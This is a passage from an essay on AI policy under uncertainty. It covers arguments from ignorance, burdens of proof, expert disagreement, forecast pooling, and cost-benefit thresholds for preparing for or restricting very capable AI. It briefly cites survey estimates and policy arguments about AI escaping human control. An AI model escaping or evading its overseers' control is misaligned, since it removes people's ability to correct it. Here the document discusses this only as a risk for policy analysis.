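AI could also have a ceiling that no one can yet argue for, because it comes from some feature of training that no theory describes. Progress in a technology can stall before anyone understands why. Suppose that an argument could be found today for only half of all possible ceilings. If there is a ceiling, the 80% search then has only a 40% chance of finding an argument for it, and a failed search lowers the credence in a ceiling from 0.30 to about 0.20. Even if a perfect search failed, the credence would fall only to about 0.18.

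Shah and colleagues also give positive reasons for the assumption, which support it more than the failed search does. They argue that AI systems have often surpassed people by methods quite unlike human ones, as in Go and in predicting the shapes of proteins, so there is little reason to expect machines to share our limits. They also point out that more computation has so far come with more capability, and that developers can probably keep adding computation.

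Someone who accepts all of this still shouldn't turn a 0.08 credence in a human ceiling into a 0.92 credence in AI far beyond human experts. The 0.92 also covers the chance that current methods stall well below the experts or that progress ends a little above them, and arguments against a human ceiling don't rule out either possibility.

### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's fallacy

Cowen and Alexander had the best-known dispute about what follows from ignorance of AI's future in 2023. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander criticized Cowen for treating ignorance as a reason for reassurance, which he called the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He said that people had long made the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive. Because nobody knew, they treated it as far away, and then progress came faster than most of them expected.

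Alexander considered whether history could strengthen Cowen's argument. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, so maybe we should expect to survive the next. He replied that we could equally count the dozen or so times that one human-like species gave rise to a cleverer one, after which, he said, the cleverer species always wiped out its predecessor. This is rough prehistory, but his point doesn't depend on the details. Anyone who appeals to a track record has to explain why it is the relevant one, and saying "we have no idea" doesn't explain that.

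He also considered the rule that an unproved danger counts as no danger. He recalled that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors found no studies on whether the virus could pass between people, and reassured the public that there was no evidence that it could. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, because, in the terms of Hahn and colleagues, nobody had run the test.

Cowen has a better argument than any of these, and much of it is in passages that Alexander does not discuss. In the essay, which the Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), he points out that nobody at the start of printing foresaw its effects, from the scientific revolution to the wars of religion. He sees no reason to think that we are better at this now. He also argues that predictions of disaster have an unfair advantage. It is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed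 than how it would hold together, so the longer people argue about AI, the gloomier they get. And since he expects the old calm to end with or without AI, he sees no "ongoing stasis" option. He concludes that we should choose the kind of radical uncertainty that offers benefits such as cheap intelligence and help against other threats to our survival. He also supports work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, and has funded some of it.

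Cowen's argument is not the safe uncertainty fallacy. His remark about gloom is good Bayesian reasoning, because if people would come up with persuasive stories of disaster whether or not AI was dangerous, those stories are weak evidence of danger. But discounting evidence of danger doesn't give us evidence of safety. The end of a stable period also doesn't make every alternative equally risky, so we can still compare their risks. Cowen's conclusion depends on a forecast, since he expects the good from radical technological change to "considerably outweigh the bad". He may be right, but it's hard to see how he could know this if nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of such a change.

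Neither man doubted that AI would become powerful. They disagreed about whether it would be dangerous, so their disagreement is relevant to the limits of AI only because people reason about capability in the same way. "We can't tell how far AI will go, so we needn't plan for it to go far" is a version of the safe uncertainty fallacy that assumes a limit on capability instead of a good outcome.

### Who has to prove what

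Soon afterwards Cowen discussed AI with the economist Russ Roberts. According to the episode description that Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case, which puts the burden of proof on them, and that they are too ready to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk.

Walton defines a burden of proof as an allocation, made within a reasoned dialogue, of how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. He gives the example of a woman who says a dry cleaner lost her dress. She has no receipt, and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because the woman was responsible for keeping the receipt. She could not win by pointing out that the cleaner had not proved she never brought the dress in.

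The ruling settles who pays but not where the dress is. A friend who knows she is careful and honest might well believe her, and wouldn't have to change his mind when he heard the verdict. Similarly, a juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, but can keep that estimate afterwards. The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, whose views *Conceptualizing fallacies* compares with Walton's, say that failing to defend a claim obliges a person to withdraw it but doesn't establish the opposite, so both sides may end up with no position.

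For this reason, people who argue about AI often talk past each other when they tell the other side to prove its case. A burden of proof is a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and we choose such rules partly for their consequences. Criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, a paper on substances that harm children's development, recommends a lower standard for public health officials, who should act when harm is more likely than not because many people could die while they wait for certainty. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to prove that their systems are safe, or require regulators to prove that they are dangerous. Either rule might be wise, but passing it would not change how likely AI is to reach a limit.

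Hahn and colleagues add that "shifting the burden of proof" does not explain what is wrong with a bad argument from ignorance. If missing evidence is a good reason to believe something, a person who points to it has met the burden. To show that it is a bad reason, we again have to ask whether anyone would have found the evidence if it existed.

### The same mistake in reverse

People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake to the safe uncertainty fallacy by arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be dangerous. Alexander's alien starship seems alarming because we know that its builders can cross the space between stars and that it is coming towards us. The example makes the mistake tempting because we know nothing of the crew's intentions, but if we knew only that an object of unknown size was somewhere in the galaxy, we would be less afraid despite knowing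 less.

The strong reading of the Asilomar principle tells us to plan as if AI will become very capable. It rests on an argument from ignorance if we plan that way because we believe AI will become very capable, and we believe that because nobody has shown a limit. Conn's version, that it is "safer to assume" that there are no upper limits, is more careful because it recommends a way of acting without having to predict what will happen.

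Walton gives a similar example, in which Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded and sensibly handles it as if it were. Walton counts this as a reasonable argument from ignorance, but Hinton objects that Larry infers only that the gun might be loaded, not that it is, and acts accordingly. Similarly, it is prudent not to bet your whole fortune on black at roulette, but that is no reason to presume that black will lose.

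Larry's caution depends on more than his ignorance, though the other premises are so obvious that they are easy to miss. People do leave guns loaded, a shot can kill, and he gives up nothing by pointing the gun at the floor. The same ignorance would not justify treating every parcel that comes to his door as a bomb. A bomb would be just as deadly, but very few parcels contain one, and the precaution would stop him from ever getting his post.

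Policies on AI also need such premises, because a lack of evidence alone can seem to support almost any policy. Andone and Lomelí Hernández (2022) describe European policymakers who argued during the pandemic that schools should stay open because there was no evidence that children could catch the virus. Someone who thought that wrongly keeping schools open was the worse error could have cited the same lack of evidence as a reason to close them.

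On the weak reading, planners only have to avoid assuming a ceiling. The lack of a good argument for a ceiling is the right reason not to assume one, just as the lack of a good argument that AI will improve indefinitely is a reason not to assume that. A planner who wants to go further and treat AI like Larry's gun rather than his parcels has to say how likely very capable AI is and how much it would cost to prepare for it.

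## How to form a belief when the experts are divided

Most planners cannot work out for themselves how likely very capable AI is, so they ask people who study it and get conflicting answers. Philosophers have mostly examined a simpler case, in which the two people who disagree are epistemic peers, meaning they are equally well informed about the question and equally able to judge it. This case shows how much disagreement alone should affect a belief, setting aside who is the better expert.

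### Disagreement between equals

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out in their heads what each diner owes for a restaurant meal. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Christensen thinks each friend should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in her own, a response philosophers call conciliation. He also thinks a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 55% should lower it on learning that an equally good forecaster, with the same data, puts it at 45%.

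Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that when two people seem to be equally good judges, each should give the other's opinion the same weight as their own. Suppose that two such friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she would expect to have been right in about seventy. She could then conclude that she was the better judge just by counting their disagreements, which Elga thinks is absurd.

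The main objection to conciliation is that it would leave us with hardly any opinions, because clever, well-informed people disagree about almost every interesting question in politics and philosophy. Elga replies that we have fewer peers than we think. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on abortion as she is.

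Something similar may explain why the sceptical and worried groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate hardly changed their minds, since their views on AI were tied to wider views about how the world changes. Elga's reply lets us keep our opinions, but it also lets each camp discount the other for seeming wrong about related questions, and both can do this with equal confidence.

Other philosophers think that a person may hold firm. On one version, the right-reasons view, whoever judged the evidence correctly should keep their belief and the other person should change theirs. If one of the diners added up correctly, telling her to abandon the right answer seems odd. But she can't tell that she got it right, because her friend feels just as sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that on this view she could reasonably keep her belief even if she knew that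 all her peers and superiors rejected it.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, takes a position in between, which he calls the total evidence view. He imagines two people whose evidence supports a credence of only 0.3 in some hypothesis. Both misread it, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. Conciliation seems to make it reasonable for them to split the difference at 0.8, even though each has learned only of the other's mistake. Kelly therefore counts the original evidence as well as the opinions. A mathematician with a correct proof should still become less sure of it if all her colleagues independently tell her it fails. As more peers give independent opinions, their views count for more and the original evidence for less.

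Kelly's critics reply that misleading evidence is still evidence. A logician seems reasonable in trusting a subtly flawed proof that a capable colleague has approved, so perhaps the two people at 0.8 are also reasonable, but wrong. The dispute is still open. According to *more hope for conciliationism*, philosophers have not settled whether evidence about our own reliability should change our beliefs about the subject at all, but if it should, conciliation probably follows.

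A planner doesn't need to wait for them to settle it. Kelly accepts that if the opinions of peers are all someone has to go on, each opinion should count equally. A minister who cannot assess a technical paper on training methods is close to that position, but will have difficulty finding out which experts are each other's peers.

### How an outsider can judge experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests looking at their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with them.

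Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they can see whether each expert answers the other's points. If one expert has a reply to every point and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show practice in debating. In the debate about AI, this method can help outsiders judge single claims, but it is much harder to tell from such exchanges which side understands AI better. For example, an outsider can see that the AI Futures Project had a good answer to the claim that human forecasters are near the limit of possible accuracy, and that its answer about learning to drive did not deal with slow drug trials.

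Counting heads works only if the heads are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. The strength of an expert's opinion as evidence for a hypothesis H is the ratio

P(the expert believes H, if H is true) / P(the expert believes H, if H is false).

Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of believing that AI will pass the human level if that is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. Learning that she believes it doubles the odds that it is true. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently would double them again. But if he agrees with whatever she thinks, his agreement adds nothing, since he would have agreed even if she were wrong. Goldman points out that even if he adopts only 40% of her opinions, his agreement still adds nothing as long as he is just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones.

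In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is true in general. It could fail, for example, if people choose their gurus well. If a thousand doctors all defer to the same specialist, their choice is some evidence that the specialist is competent. AI researchers are only partly independent of one another. They run their own experiments, but they also read the same papers and look at the same graphs of progress, so a survey of thousands of them contains far fewer independent opinions than respondents.

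Credentials also depend on agreement among experts, because established experts award them. They can separate an AI researcher from someone who has only read the headlines, but they don't help much when highly qualified people disagree. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award but expect very different things from current methods. It is also unclear which credential is relevant. Building a neural network, measuring economic growth and making well-calibrated forecasts are different skills, and judging how capable AI can become may require all of them.

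Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This comparison is useful because one group has an interest that the other lacks. In AI, almost every expert has an interest. The leaders of AI companies gain from high forecasts when they are raising money, and perhaps from modest ones when a legislature is considering strict rules. Safety researchers depend on funders who take very capable AI seriously. An academic with a rival approach has a stronger case for a grant if today's methods are about to stall. A forecast therefore deserves more attention when it goes against the forecaster's interest, though having an interest does not make a forecast false.

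People also choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that many people become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world, and then work alongside others who agree. They add that the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about human extinction. A small survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is consistent with this. Its 42 respondents gave an average chance of 23% that human-level AI, once invented, would escape control and cause a catastrophe, but the 14 who called themselves experts gave 39%. The essay attributes the difference to selection, since people who were not worried would be unlikely to spend years becoming experts.

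Selection can also work in the other direction. A researcher who is sure that current methods will succeed has good reason to join a company that is scaling them up, which may leave more doubters in universities. Two thirds of participants in the AAAI survey were academics, so this could partly explain why 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would be enough. But selection alone doesn't show that a belief is wrong.

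Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Few people could work out today when the next century's eclipses will fall, but anyone standing outside in the right place on the right day can see whether the astronomers were correct. Novices can check forecasts of AI test scores in the same way, but they can't check a forecast of a ceiling until progress has stopped for long enough to convince people that it won't start again. Until a trend ends, someone who predicts every year that it will continue will have a better record than someone who keeps predicting its end. So the recent record is a good reason to distrust anyone who named a particular obstacle that models soon overcame, but a weaker reason to trust the trend-followers about where the trend will lead.

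An outsider who tries all five tests may still end up unsure. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a critique of Goldman and those who followed him, concludes that novices cannot reliably use such tests to reach a better-justified view, because using them well takes expertise. That seems too pessimistic about easy cases, such as an expert paid by a company to praise its product. But it is about right for the question of how capable AI can become, where the tests can exclude some people but leave many serious experts who disagree.

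### Combining three forecasts

A planner who has decided which experts to listen to still has to turn their forecasts into a single credence. Pooling does this by combining the experts' probabilities with a fixed formula. As an invented example, suppose three experts make forecasts about the next twenty years. In the high state, AI goes far beyond the best human experts within that time. In the low state, it levels off before getting that far. The experts' credences in the high state are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60.

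The simplest method is linear pooling, which is a weighted average:

pooled credence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where the p's are the experts' credences and the w's are their weights, which add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is 0.72/3, or 0.24.

Another method averages the odds instead. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the three experts' odds are about 0.020, 0.111 and 1.5. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

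pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃)^(1/3).

This gives odds of about 0.15, which convert to a probability of about 0.13 when divided by one plus the odds. A planner who used the median expert's estimate would get 0.10.

None of these methods gives 0.60. Averaging the estimates and pooling the odds both produce a result between the lowest and highest estimates, which equals the highest only if every expert with any weight agrees on it. A planner who adopts 0.60 because a respected expert believes it has in effect given the other two experts no weight. That may be justified if those two are bad at their jobs, but the disagreement alone can't justify it.

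Under linear pooling, however, the average can never fall below the boldest expert's credence multiplied by that expert's weight. Here that minimum is 0.60 × 1/3, or 0.20, which would be the planner's credence if the other two experts were certain of the low state. This is the best support that disagreement gives to the third step of the no-consensus argument, that the possibility of highly capable AI deserves real weight. It holds only if the boldest expert deserves a third of the weight. With a weight of one in a hundred, the same forecast would guarantee a credence of only 0.006. Similarly, the most sceptical expert's credence of 0.02 would keep the average below 0.68 even if the other two were certain of the high state.

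Extreme opinions affect the pooled odds much more than the average. If the sceptic's credence fell from 0.02 to 0.0001, the average would fall only from 0.24 to 0.23, but the pooled odds would give less than 0.03 instead of 0.13. A single credence of zero would make the pooled odds zero whatever anyone else thought. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* faced this problem when converting its survey answers into odds, and changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. This had the odd result that a respondent who had written 99.9% counted as more certain than one who had written 100%.

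The right formula depends on why the experts disagree. If the planner thinks that exactly one of them has the right picture of AI, and that each is equally likely to be that one, the simple average follows from the laws of probability. The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. If a new result doubles every expert's odds of the high state, the pooled odds also double, so the planner gets the same answer by pooling before or after the news. With a simple average, the answer is 0.32 if the experts update first, but 0.39 if the planner pools first and then updates the 0.24.

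The mismatch disappears if the planner also updates the weights. An expert who thought the high state likely would have found the new result less surprising, and so deserves more weight after it. With the new weights, the average of the updated credences is also 0.39. Track records should enter the calculation in this way. Experts who predicted the evidence better than others gain weight, by an amount that depends on how much better they predicted it.

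### When disagreement should widen a forecast

Disagreement among experts can be a reason to be less certain, and their combined opinions can also be more accurate than a single expert's. Both can be true, depending on why the experts disagree.

Suppose three experts forecast the year in which AI will reach some milestone. Their best guesses are 2030, 2045 and 2060, and each allows for a typical error (a standard deviation) of five years. If each relies on a different theory and the planner doesn't know which theory is right, the planner's forecast has to cover all three. The variance of that forecast, which is the square of its typical error, is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their best guesses. That is 25 + 150 = 175, so the typical error rises from five years to about thirteen. The planner should be less confident than the experts, because each expert has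 left out the possibility that one of the others is right.

Suppose forecasters share a theory and differ only because each makes independent random mistakes in applying it. Averaging their forecasts partly cancels these mistakes. If each forecaster is typically wrong by nine years, the average of nine forecasts will typically be wrong by only three, because the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasters.

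Real forecasters share some of their errors too. If their shared error is typically eight years and each forecaster's independent error is typically six, a single forecaster will typically be wrong by ten years. Averaging nine forecasts reduces the typical error to a little over eight years, and averaging more will never get it below eight. AI forecasters probably have a lot of error in common, since they extrapolate from the same few years of progress.

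Independent evidence can raise a pooled credence above every expert's estimate. Suppose that two experts both started with a credence of 0.10 in the high state, and that each then found different evidence that raised it to 0.25. Someone with both pieces of evidence should have a credence of 0.50, because each piece triples the odds. Averaging the two estimates would give only 0.25. But in this case the credence rises because the experts agree, and the planner has to know that their evidence is separate.

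In one famous case, disagreement itself pushes the answer in one direction. In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists what interest rate to use when comparing future benefits with present costs. If one economist says 1% and another says 7%, a benefit of a million dollars in 200 years is worth about $137,000 today at the first rate and about $1.33 at the second. The average of the two values is about $68,000, which corresponds to a rate of 1.35%. Using the average rate of 4% would give only $392. The low rate dominates over long periods because the high rate makes the future benefit worth so little that its value barely affects the average.

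People who want to plan for high capability would get the same effect with AI for some quantities, but not for credences in the high state. If one expert thinks the length of the tasks AI can do will double every year for eight years, and another thinks it will double every four years, they expect 256-fold and fourfold increases over that period. These average to 130-fold, while averaging their numbers of doublings would give only a 32-fold increase. The difference arises because growth compounds. A credence doesn't compound, so averaging credences gives the bold expert's view no such extra weight. Even the 130-fold figure is an average of two very different futures, and neither expert expects an increase close to it.

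### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

All this arithmetic assumes that the experts' numbers have a sound basis. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI, because forecasters have no sound way of estimating them.

The risk of a house fire can be estimated by counting past fires, but human extinction from AI has no such reference class of similar past cases. Critics of AI extinction forecasts argue that we can learn little from the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can use physics and observations of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. There is no such theory of technological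 progress and government, so forecasters must rely on their own judgement, and the critics regard the resulting probabilities as guesses.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it above 1%. A high estimate among the experts was at least a hundred times a low one among the superforecasters. These estimates are about extinction, so their spread doesn't measure disagreement about how capable AI can become.

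Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that the track records we might use to choose between forecasters can't reveal exaggerated small risks. Forecasters F and G predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them. G does too, but never reports less than 1%, even when the real chance is one in a million. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. We would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better than G under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

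These figures depend on scoring all the forecasts together. If we looked only at G's forecasts of 1%, we could detect G's exaggeration much sooner. Suppose G gave 1% to a thousand events that each had a one-in-a-million chance. If the 1% were right, about ten of them should happen, and the chance that none would is roughly one in 23,000. So we could in principle detect exaggerated small risks if we had a thousand comparable events to check, but extinction has no comparable events to serve as a reference class.

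Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state that restricts people's freedom has to justify this to them, and that it can't do so with a number nobody can explain. This is a good reason to demand more than a pooled probability before banning something, but a much weaker objection to spending money on research. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that justifying forecasts matters less when the stakes of a policy are lower.

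Forecasting how capable AI will become also differs from forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, since milestones are less unusual than extinction and forecasters can build up a record, but they worry about vague or watered-down questions. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined matching human intelligence as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A credence in the high state could have the same defect if nobody defined "far beyond the best human experts".

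Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, just less clear ones. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers, while a number lets others see exactly how far they disagree and what would change their minds. They point to the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, another event with no standard reference class. Some commentators wrote that it would not happen, and President Biden called it a "distinct possibility". On Metaculus, the combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February.

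One success can't show that forecasters are reliable, and this question had a clear answer within a year, whereas a question about ceilings may stay open for decades. But the reply is right that people who avoid numbers still rely on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is also a prediction about an event with no reference class, and a government that follows their advice is relying on it. If no single number is good enough, a planner can use a range, but still needs some view of the probabilities.

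## Comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes

A government could make two mistakes: preparing for very capable AI that never arrives, or failing to prepare for very capable AI that does. How likely such AI must be to justify preparing depends on how much harm each mistake would do. People who make the no-consensus argument usually say that needless preparation would do little harm and that being caught unprepared would be disastrous.

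In *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017), Yampolskiy says that "we will still be in great shape" if AI proves less capable than expected, and that it is "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI. Taken literally, the second claim can't be right, because a country that spent its whole income on AI safety would have nothing left for food.

Shah and colleagues make a more careful claim about Google DeepMind's safety plan, which assumes that today's methods will keep improving. They say that if those methods stall, much of the research will lose its relevance, but the plan will "fail relatively gracefully" because AI that has stopped improving is less likely to do severe harm. This is true, but it covers only severe harms from AI and leaves out the downsides of the precautions. Elsewhere they accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive,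 but they take some anyway because they think waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option when the harm could be severe.

Graceful failure also depends on the precaution, since an unnecessary ban would usually cost much more than an unnecessary research programme.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government could face either the high or the low state that the three experts were forecasting. It can carry on as usual, prepare by paying for safety research and testing, or restrict what developers may build. The table gives an invented loss for each option in each state, in arbitrary units.

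| | Low state | High state |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 0 | 200 |
| Prepare | 10 | 60 |
| Restrict AI | 55 | 40 |

Very capable AI might turn out well even if nobody prepares, so the loss of 200 is an average over good and bad outcomes. Preparing reduces that average to 60, but wastes 10 if AI levels off. Restricting AI reduces it a little further, to 40, but if AI would have levelled off anyway, people give up useful technology worth 55 for no benefit.

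Let p be the government's credence in the high state. The expected losses are

carry on: 200p

prepare: 10(1 − p) + 60p = 10 + 50p

restrict: 55(1 − p) + 40p = 55 − 15p.

Preparing is better than carrying on when 10 + 50p is less than 200p, which is true when the probability p is above 10/150, or about 0.07. Restricting is better than preparing only when 55 − 15p is less than 10 + 50p, which is true when p is above 45/65, or about 0.69.

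Both thresholds come from the same formula:

threshold = cost if needless / (cost if needless + saving if needed).

Preparing costs 10 more than carrying on if it is needless and saves 140 if it is needed. Restricting costs 45 more than preparing if it is needless and saves only 20 more if it is needed. With these numbers, "better safe than sorry" is a good argument for preparing but a bad one for going on to restrict, because restricting needlessly is a bigger mistake than failing to restrict when it is needed.

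Averaging the three experts' credences gave 0.24, and pooling their odds gave 0.13. At 0.24, the expected loss is 48 for carrying on, 22 for preparing and about 51 for restricting. At 0.13, the losses are 26, 16.5 and about 53. Preparing is best in both cases, so the government doesn't have to decide which pooling formula is right. Two of the experts should also agree on preparing, even though their credences are 0.60 and 0.10. Only the sceptic, at 0.02, should want to carry on.

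If the government could only carry on or restrict, the threshold would be 55/215, or about 0.26, which is close to the average credence of 0.24. The choice between restricting and carrying on can therefore seem close even when preparing would be much better than either.

The experts' disagreement has little effect on this calculation. It keeps the credence above zero, at which the government should always carry on, but the losses determine how high the credence must be to justify preparing. If all three experts had said 0.10, the government should prepare even though they agreed. If they had said 0.01, 0.02 and 0.15, the highest estimate would be fifteen times the lowest, but the average would be only 0.06 and the government should carry on.

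### A calculation with real prices

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to do such a calculation with realistic figures. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they design safety policies. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

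This would be the value of removing the whole risk, so Jones also estimates how much of that risk spending can remove. In his central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy would then be to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk were 0.5%, the figure would be 8.3%. Jones counts only the interests of people already alive.

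If the rest of the central case stays the same, the best amount to spend under Jones's formula is zero when the risk of extinction is below about 0.24%, or when spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. Jones tries values from 0 to 99% for this share, which suggests that nobody knows what it is.

The result in the invented table also depends on how much preparing would help. Suppose preparing reduces the loss in the high state from 200 only to 190, rather than to 60. The threshold for preparing then rises from 0.07 to 0.5, and the government should carry on at both pooled credences. A possible catastrophe is a reason to prepare only if preparing would make it less likely or less bad, but people who argue for preparing often dwell on how terrible it would be.

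Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree with Jones that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They warn governments against relying on the longtermist argument, which gives great weight to all the people who might live in the future. That argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now to reduce the risk of extinction, so they think a democratic government cannot use it. If every loss in the table's high state were a thousand times larger, restricting AI would be better than preparing at any credence above about 0.002. Even the sceptic, whose credence is 0.02, would then have to support restrictions.

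### Measures that help in one case and harm in the other

So far "preparing" has been a single option with a small cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to planning for superintelligence is that many real measures don't fit that description. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that some defences against uncontrollable AI would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and that some defences suited to a normal technology would make uncontrollable AI more dangerous. Their two cases don't quite match the high and low states, because they expect AI to keep improving under human control, but the objection applies to the high and low states in much the same way.

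Their main example is limiting who may hold powerful models, which they call nonproliferation. If AI might escape human control, this policy would help because a government could watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. But if the main danger is that people will use AI against one another, the same policy gives those few companies too much power. It also leaves many products relying on the same few models, so an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product that relies on it, as makers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

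Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run the model and alter it. This spreads power and gives defenders a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, but nobody can take the weights back if the model proves dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend that governments cautiously promote open release for now and be ready to change course.

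The government in the example can include this objection in its table. Suppose its preparations include a licensing system that leaves three companies in control of the best models, so that preparing needlessly costs 50 instead of 10. The threshold for preparing rises to 50/190, or about 0.26, which is above both pooled credences, so the government should carry on without preparing. It would do better still to drop the licences and keep the research. In general, it should look first for measures that are useful in both states.

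Kapoor and Narayanan say more about the costs of restrictions in a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They argue that such action would have to keep getting harsher. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no similar bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict those models too, and Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether it would go on to restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

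If they are right, the doubtful number in the table is the loss of 40 for restricting AI in the high state. Suppose the restrictions gain only a few months and the loss is 80. Restricting would then be worse than preparing in both states, so no credence that AI will become very capable, even certainty, could justify it.

Their evidence from history is more mixed, as they acknowledge. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking now depends on encryption. But terrorists' use of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of government surveillance, which Americans have largely accepted.

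Restrictions on AI don't always get harsher, and a short one does much less damage than a permanent one. In June 2026 the American government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, and the company cut off access to the models (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Less than three weeks later the government lifted the controls and access began to return (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). But this restriction applied to foreign users in general, most of whom had surely done nothing wrong, and Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions partly because they burden people who are not responsible for the harm.

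### Limiting freedom on a disputed belief

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state must justify its restrictions because a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This requirement doesn't depend on the size of any loss. It counts against requiring a licence to develop certain AI models, but not against public funding for defences. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because they thought the state was exceeding its authority and had not given them a convincing reason.

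This objection shares the no-consensus argument's premise but opposes its most drastic conclusions, such as a ban. If experts disagree about whether AI will far exceed human abilities, then reasonable people can reject the belief that it will. The more serious the disagreement, the harder it is to justify a ban to the people who would have to obey it.

The usual reply is that inaction also imposes a disputed belief. If a company builds a system that some experts think could kill everyone, people who share that fear can't opt out, even though they can reasonably reject the company's judgement that the risk is acceptable. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, doubts that superintelligence is imminent but knows of no conclusive argument against it. He concludes that sceptics must accept that they may be wrong, and that this "should weigh heavily on collective decision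 making". Bengio similarly complains that many people who aren't worried rely on intuition rather than a convincing chain of reasoning.

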